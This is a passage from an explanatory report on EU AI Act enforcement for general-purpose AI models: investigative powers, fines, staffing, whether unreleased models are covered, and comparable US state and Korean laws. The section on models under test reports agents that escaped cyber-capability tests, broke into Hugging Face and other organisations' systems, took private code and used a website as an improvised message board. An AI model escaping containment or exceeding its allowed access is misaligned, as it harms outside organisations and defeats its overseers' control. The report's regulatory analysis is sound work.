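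Overly lenient guidelines are harder to correct than overly strict ones, though. A provider can challenge an adverse decision in court if the guidelines are too strict, but no provider has a reason to complain if they are too lenient. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, so a lenient mistake could last for years. The Future of Life Institute argues that other parties matter more because the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. Downstream providers can file complaints, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, and the scientific panel can issue alerts.

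A third complaint, which comes from the companies, is that soft law becomes binding in practice. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission maintains that the code imposes no obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. The Commission is legally right, and Meta and xAI showed that a large company can decline. But the office that helped organise the code also judges the alternatives to it, and its staff will naturally compare them with the code they know. A small company without a large legal team may feel that it has little choice but to sign.

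The Omnibus removed one formal way for the code to gain legal force. Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The legislators deleted that power because they thought a document with such limited effect did not strictly need this approval. The deletion protects companies from having a voluntary code later become general law, but it also removes a step in which a committee of member states would have examined the code.

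### The AI Omnibus

The Omnibus shows what happens when soft instruments arrive too late. The Act has strict rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that sift job applications or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device. Companies were supposed to meet those rules by following harmonised standards, with national authorities supervising the companies. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule and many member states had not set up their authorities.

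The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its first changes on 26 March 2026 and, after a deal with the Council, the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. The process took eight months, which weakens the argument that only soft law can keep pace with AI, although legislators rarely have such a firm deadline.

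The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay can be longer in practice, because a system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from most of the rules until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain in use for years without meeting those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

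The Omnibus delayed those rules but added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not offer a system made for either purpose, or a general system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. A frontier developer's image generator can fall into the second group. But the ban applies to the finished system, and the legislators stated that it should not stop companies from developing the underlying capability. Organisations that use such a system break the ban only if they use it to make the prohibited material.

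The AI Office also now supervises more AI systems, including those in the largest online platforms and search engines. If the American company runs a chatbot on its own model, the office now supervises both the model and the chatbot. The same applies if another company in the same corporate group runs the chatbot. Spanish authorities still supervise a Spanish firm's recruitment tool built on the American model. National authorities also still supervise several kinds of system, including AI for critical infrastructure, the courts and most regulated products, even when one company makes both the model and the system.

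A national authority that suspects a violation in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will. This wider remit adds work for an office that was about to start enforcing the rules on models. The Omnibus requires that the office have "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee money or staff.

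Very little changed for model providers. Articles 51 to 56 contain the classification rules, the providers' duties and the provisions on codes, and the only amendment to them concerns how the Commission assesses and approves a code. The 10²⁵ threshold and the August 2027 deadline for older models are unchanged. The Commission can still adjust the threshold by delegated act. That power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

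## How the European Commission investigates and fines a provider

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a model provider answer questions, open its model to testing, restrict or withdraw the model, and pay a fine. The Act gives some of these powers to the AI Office, but any reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. A case usually moves from informal talks to binding questions, tests, formal proceedings and a decision, but the Commission may skip steps. It can do most of its investigating before it opens proceedings.

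### How the Commission learns of a problem

The AI Office monitors whether providers comply with the Act and with any code they have signed, but it also depends on tips from others. If the Spanish firm with the recruitment tool asks the imaginary American company for documentation and gets nothing useful, the firm can complain to the Commission, as a downstream provider, about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the firm to sign a form, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give its reasons for complaining.

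The firm must also give its name. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused provider can get access to the complaint file when it defends itself. A small firm may well hesitate to accuse the company whose model its product runs on.

People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which has a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Insiders are probably the best source on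 safety tests that a provider left out of its reports, since hardly anyone else would know about them.

Members of the public have no direct way to complain to the Commission about models, because its general complaint tool excludes Articles 53 to 55. They can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which may ask the Commission to use its powers if the authority's own work requires it. The Future of Life Institute thinks such complaints could concern models as well as finished AI systems, but nobody has confirmed that reading in practice.

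The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The Commission appointed the panel's members, most of them academics, for renewable 24-month terms, with at most three nationals from any country. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and records a special meeting on 9 October 2026. The members discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

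According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel itself cannot compel a provider to do anything, but it can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

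### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office normally begins with a technical compliance dialogue, discussing a provider's methods and pressing for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these talks a "first tool of choice". The office held such talks during the year before its powers began. Mätzler, who saw the supervision of that period closely because his firm represents providers, describes it as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Act also allows, but does not require, the office to start a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access or measures.

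If talks are not enough, the Commission can send the provider a request for information. The request can cover the documentation the provider already had to prepare and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 91*, it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

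The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

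Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system under the office's direct supervision, but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models and states that the provider "shall supply" the information, so a model provider would be unwise to treat the letter as optional.

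### Testing the model

The imaginary company states in its Model Report that testers got past its safeguards in only 3 of 100 attempts. If the AI Office doubts the figure and the company's documents do not settle the matter, it can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model for compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient. The office can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks, even if it does not suspect a breach. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board.

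The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, goes much further. The Commission may request:

- the model weights
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running

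A tester with an ordinary customer account could check whether the provider's block on hacking works, but would need the internal version to learn much about what the model can do without the block. If the Commission had the weights, it could in principle run the model on its own hardware, where the provider could not quietly change it between tests.

The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and may set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot meet the request with a connection too slow to be useful. Its demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider asked for a model's weights could argue that access to an internal API would have been enough.

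The Commission can also require the provider to disable logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the tests. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust its model to pass them. But logs also help a company detect theft, and it may reasonably resist disabling them while outsiders have access to its model. The regulation leaves the Commission to decide in each case which logs the provider must disable.

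Independent experts may run the tests for the Commission. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with a provider during at least the previous 12 months. This check could rule out some of the best candidates, because the people with the most experience testing frontier models have often gained it by working for the developers.

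The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. A provider may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

### Orders to fix or withdraw a model

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training summaries and representatives. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores any of these requests can be fined.

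The list leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the imaginary company had skipped its outside evaluations, the Commission could fine it for the breach but could not use the first kind of measure to make it carry them out. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before it could request mitigation. The wording on withdrawal requires no evaluation, so the Commission appears able to use its harshest measure more easily than a milder one. A court would still expect a withdrawal to be proportionate.

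A provider can often avoid a formal request by offering commitments. If, during a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour to end a case without a finding against them.

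The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

The Commission's power to order interim measures may not survive a legal challenge. The power appears in the implementing regulation but not in Article 93, and the Commission adopted that regulation under provisions that let it set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that an emergency ban is not part of an evaluation or of such proceedings. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only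 sets out how to do so quickly. Until a court decides, a request under Article 93 is the safer choice when there is time for one. The consequences of disobeying a request are also clearer, because disobeying an interim measure is not among the listed grounds for a fine.

### From preliminary findings to a decision

If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the provider preliminary findings that set out the case against the provider. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can ask for more time before the deadline passes, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that serve purely as evidence. That is short for a dispute about how to test a frontier model, so the provider would have to put most of its technical detail in the annexes.

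The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, but may not share it with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold some documents from these advisers too, and nobody on the provider's side has a right to see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The provider's engineers may therefore have to help answer a case without seeing all the evidence, which matters if the dispute is over a rival's test results.

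If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the proceedings, the complainant can give its views before they are closed. The Commission can reopen the case later if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision rested on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### The size of the fine

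The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × turnover

Three percent of turnover equals €15 million when turnover is €500 million, so the fixed amount applies below that turnover and the percentage applies above it.

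| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €60 billion | €1.8 billion | €1.8 billion |

For a start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine exceeds a year's income. However, the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account commitments that the provider made in a dialogue or by signing a code, though the Act does not guarantee a lower fine in return. Christoph notes that the ceiling is lower than those of the Digital Services Act (6 per cent) and the EU's data protection regulation (4 per cent).

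The Commission can impose a fine on any of four grounds, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently:

- it infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- it failed to answer a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- it failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- it refused access to a model for an evaluation

Refusing information or access is therefore punishable by itself. A provider with a turnover of €60 billion that will not let the Commission test its model risks a fine of up to €1.8 billion, even if the model is safe and the Commission never finds another breach. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for refusals, although Christoph gives one of 1 per cent or €7.5 million. According to Mondaq, those figures belong to Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems.

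A very rich company might still prefer a fine to handing over its weights. For AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, the amended Act adds inspections of premises and penalties that accumulate daily, but Articles 91 to 93 provide for neither in the case of models. Many frontier developers run chatbots on their own models, so the office can inspect them as chatbot makers. It is not yet clear how much the office could learn about the model that way.

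The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. The five years restart if it requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total cannot exceed ten years. If the imaginary company stopped an infringement in March 2027 and received a request in March 2030, the Commission would have until March 2035. Further steps could extend this to March 2037, and any time a court spends reviewing the Commission's decision would be added.

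A fined provider can appeal to the EU courts in Luxembourg. They may cancel or reduce the fine, but they may also increase it.

### Staff and expertise

Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary with the date and with who is counted. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* gave a total of about 125 in October 2026.

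The number of enforcement staff matters more than the total. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027, which would bring the two units to roughly 110. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had already warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

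The AI Office has long had problems with funding and recruitment. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in 2025, compared the office's budget of €46.5 million with £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but does not enforce a law like the AI Act. At the time, the office had recruited specialists from Google and the British institute but still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until the end of July 2026.

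A few dozen capable people can question several developers and run some tests, especially with outside experts. They would struggle to evaluate every new frontier model while also defending a large fine in court against companies with far more lawyers and engineers. The office will therefore have to choose its cases. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reports that the office is expected to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. This is a sensible use of a small staff, because it can put the same questions to many companies.

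### Pressure from Washington

Most of the companies that the AI Office supervises are American, and President Trump firmly opposes regulating the sector. According to The New Indian Express, EU investigations of technology companies have already angered the US government, and some European lawmakers and experts doubt that the EU is willing to confront AI developers. These doubts are not evidence that American pressure has changed any decision under the AI Act, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it led the Commission to delay a case.

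American law has caused a more visible problem. After the US export control orders, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. The new power to demand access only partly solves the problem. If the US government had forbidden a developer to share a model with foreigners, the developer would have to break either American law or the Commission's order, and it could tell the Commission that it had no real choice. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access to frontier models, but a plan agreed with the developers would not remove an American licence requirement.

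### Whether to begin with dialogue

Supporters of dialogue can point out that a small office learns faster from companies that cooperate. Nobody has settled how to test for several of the risks in the code, and a company's engineers may explain more in a meeting than its lawyers would put in a formal reply. Talking first does little to weaken the Commission's legal position, because an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year time limit on fines.

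Critics worry that the talks could replace enforcement. Think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter in July 2026 urging the office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise, The Next Web reported. Informal talks are private, so customers and competitors cannot tell whether a company has promised anything. A vague answer in these talks also carries much less legal risk than a vague answer to an Article 91 request. Christoph warned that if early dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the office wanted to avoid confrontation.

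Christoph recommends the Commission's early work under the Digital Services Act as a model. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. He acknowledges that the team behind those cases had more staff and years of experience with competition law.

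The AI Office seems to have partly followed this advice, since it sent the binding August requests within a month of gaining the power to do so. The requests may also have worked, since the AI Accountability Lab's count of public training summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December. A change in how the lab counts related models may explain some of the increase, and some companies may have been about to publish anyway. But the companies in the second set of requests had ignored a year of invitations to talk, so more dialogue with them was unlikely to achieve much.

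## Whether the EU AI Act covers models still being tested

Most of a provider's duties under the AI Act begin when it places a model on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under security testing had entered other organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, an unreleased model carried out most of the intrusion. The Commission now has to decide whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

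### What happened in the tests

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off their usual safeguards. AI agents running on the models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets, where they downloaded private code. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model.

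OpenAI had some warning of the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also gained access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek, a mistake at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave the model real internet access in what should have been a simulation.

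More cases came to light later. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious claims. OpenAI's agents also used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Punto Informatico reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

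### The Commission's response up to December 2026

- 31 July: Commission officials say that both companies briefed them before going public, and leave open whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express.
- Late August: The AI Office sends its first requests for information to leading developers.
- 9 October: The scientific panel holds its special meeting on loss of control.
- 14 October: Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating both companies.
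- 6 November: The AI Office sends both companies specific questions about the incidents.
- 24 November: The Commission receives their replies.
- 4 December: Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December, or possibly in January.

Accounts differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents. Bloomberg's sources put it in October. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the specific questions went out on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her account is more direct, and it fits KultureGeek's report that each company received two requests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the earlier request was more general, though it included a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office had judged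 the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

The scientific panel contributed to the later questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

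*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that, according to a spokesperson, it had "only sent requests for information". A request for information gathers evidence, while formal proceedings open a case that can end in a fine. Press reports of an "investigation" can give the impression that a formal case exists even when the Commission has only requested information.

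### The argument against coverage

The companies' best argument runs as follows:

1. Articles 53 to 55 impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models.
2. The definition of such a model in Article 3(63) leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.
3. Article 2(8) also excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service.
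4. The companies were testing these models before release.
5. The Act therefore imposed no duties on the companies in respect of these models.

In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the lawyer Zhang Ying reaches much the same conclusion from the definitions. Zhang calls the exclusion a structural gap, because legislators designed the Act around finished models. Recital 97 also supports the companies, since it says the obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

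Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's experimental model could qualify, but a company that builds models to sell, or to improve the ones it sells, would struggle to show that scientific research was its only purpose.

The Commission would be unwise to build its case on the exception in Article 2(8) for "testing in real world conditions", even though a model that got onto the internet might seem to meet it. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. That definition describes a deliberate trial, and these incidents were accidents in tests that should have been closed.

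The weakest premise is that the companies had not yet released the models. This seems false for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, and the exclusion does not cover tests a company runs on a model after releasing it.

### The argument for coverage

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" supports applying the duty to models still being tested, because it would add little if the duty never applied before release. But it doesn't prove that the duty applies then. The companies can answer that the word would still add something, since a provider goes on developing a model after release and can look back at risks from earlier stages.

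Other parts of the Act also suggest that obligations start early. The duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 can begin before training does, and Recital 97 states that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The companies could reply that the legislators expressly wrote an early duty into Article 52 but not into Article 55. They could also cite settled EU case law that a recital cannot override an article.

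A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took a position between the two. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position has little basis in the text. Neither exclusion ends when a model escapes, and the escapes did not place these models on the market, because nobody supplied them to the organisations they broke into. The position is still attractive as policy, because it leaves ordinary experiments alone and targets the ones that harm outsiders.

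Bloomberg's sources described a better argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument focuses on the provider's precautions rather than the escaped model. Both companies already sold systemic-risk models, so they needed a working risk-management system. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model the Act covers.

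In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that one can draw a clear boundary around a model at deployment. This helps explain why the Act's text fits these events so badly, since an agent that escapes a test can harm outsiders before deployment.

### Three kinds of model

| Model involved | Does the Act apply on the narrow reading? | Does it apply on the broad reading? |
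|---|---|---|
| Already released, then tested again | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased research model | Not before release | Yes, from the large pre-training run or at least from the escape |
| Used only inside the company | Only if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights | Yes, if the model carries systemic risk |

The Commission's case is easiest for the released model, GPT-5.6, but the Commission must show that the model was on the EU market when it was used in the test. The date matters because the US administration asked OpenAI in June to hold the model back for a time. Switching off the safeguards should not help OpenAI, because the underlying model stays the same. For the Claude incidents, the Commission would also have to establish which models were involved and when Anthropic released them.

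Whether the Act covers an unreleased model may depend largely on the guidelines' rule that a developer's further training counts as part of the same model. If OpenAI's unreleased model came from the same pre-training run as a product already on sale, the Commission could argue that the model was legally on the market, even though no customer had used that version. But if a product from that run was released before August 2025, the same argument would give OpenAI until August 2027 to comply.

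The AI Office can ask which models share a training run, but the answer would come from the company itself. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several think tanks, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in a November open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

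If the unreleased model came from a new training run, the narrow reading is hard to rebut. But the exclusion would end when the model was released, and the provider would then need a complete risk assessment. If the model had escaped before release, that would be obvious evidence for the assessment.

Internal use raises a different problem, because a company can use a model without selling or studying it. Suppose the imaginary American company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot. Under the guidelines, the model would probably count as placed on the market, since the work is essential to a product for others. If the model only sorts the company's own meeting notes, recital 97 would exempt it, provided the use affects nobody's rights. The text is unclear about a model that helps to build the next model, which falls somewhere between these examples.

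If the internal model escaped and copied people's personal data, the company could no longer claim to meet the condition that the model's use affects nobody's rights. An escape would then have a legal consequence with some basis in the text, but only for models in use inside a company. A model under test could still fall within the research exclusions.

### Whether these were serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, the kind that providers must report, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

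- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An intrusion is not on the list, so whether it counts depends on its consequences. If the agents took personal data, the incident may have led to a breach of data protection duties. Stolen code and the cost of repairing servers might count as serious harm to property, though the definition gives no threshold. The definition also refers to AI systems, and Article 55 applies it to models without adapting it.

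The code of practice is clearer because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's wording may imply that only attacks on the provider count, but even then OpenAI's incident could qualify, because the agents also got into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Whether Anthropic's incidents qualify depends more on the code's broader wording or on what happened to the three organisations.

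Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. Both positions are possible because the duty to report under Article 55 applies only if the Act covers the model, however severe the incident.

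OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence of whether the Act covers models still being tested. It reported the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report on RubyGems or the German-language website, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The article infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. But a cautious company might also report a major incident without accepting that the Act required it to.

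### What the code requires before release

The code contains the clearest text the Commission can rely on for risks before release, and both companies signed it. Its commitments on testing and security apply during development, and signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

Virkkunen repeated that last rule on 1 December and attributed it to the Act, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). The wording actually comes from the code, which is voluntary. The Commission cannot fine a provider for missing a commitment that appears only in the code, and the code cannot bring a model within the Act if an article excludes it. In a dispute, the code can still show what precautions the companies themselves considered appropriate.

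The companies could also defend themselves on timing. The incidents they disclosed in July happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, and during the AI Office's first year of leniency towards signatories. The Commission could reply that the underlying duties had applied since August 2025. It would have a stronger case over anything the companies failed to fix after 2 August, which may be why it asked what they had changed.

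### What a court ruling would change

A ruling is probably years away, because the Commission must first open proceedings, adopt a decision and defend it in Luxembourg.

If the court adopted the narrow reading, the Act would still apply in full to released models, but a developer could keep its most capable model in-house for research indefinitely, with no duty under Article 55 to report an accident. Virkkunen has said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company that followed this advice but kept experimenting with the system would stay outside the Act. New guidelines could not override the ruling, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover such models. Zhang expects lawmakers eventually to create a "quasi-provider" category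 for companies whose models are still in training or testing.

The broad reading would require developers to assess whether they can contain a model before they run a dangerous test, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Since the duty covers only systemic-risk models, it would burden few companies. The greater concern is that those companies might test less. The Act requires adversarial testing, and measuring the worst a model can do often requires turning off its safeguards. If every accident led to a fine, developers would have a reason to avoid such tests or keep quiet about the results. A court could reduce that risk by requiring adequate precautions rather than perfect containment. Under that standard, OpenAI would still have to explain why its staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

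The court might also avoid the question. If the Commission based its case only on GPT-5.6 Sol and other released models, it would be more likely to win, and the judges would not need to decide how the Act treats unreleased ones. But the precedent would then cover only released models, which are the easy case, and not the unreleased model that did most of the work at Hugging Face.

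## Applying the frontier-model laws of US states and South Korea

Laws in three US states avoid part of the EU's difficulty with unreleased models. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a large enough model, and the biggest companies must also manage the risks of models they use only internally. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy much of SB 53, often word for word. South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on AI with one part on very large models.

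All four laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for presuming systemic risk. The imaginary American company trained its model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the laws' frontier duties do not apply to it. Suppose the company now trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of $2 billion last year. It is then a "large frontier developer" in all three states, because its revenue exceeds $500 million.

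| | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | AI businesses whose systems qualify |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Notices and labels for AI output |
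| What they report | Incidents, within 15 days | Incidents, within 72 hours | Incidents, within 72 hours | Results of risk assessment and mitigation |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Minister of Science and ICT |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 30 million won (about $20,300) |
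| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 | 22 January 2026, with fines generally deferred for at least a year |

The state threshold appears to leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether the legislature should update the definition.

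### What each state requires

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain actions by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

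When the company releases the model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the document that developers often publish with a new model, can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

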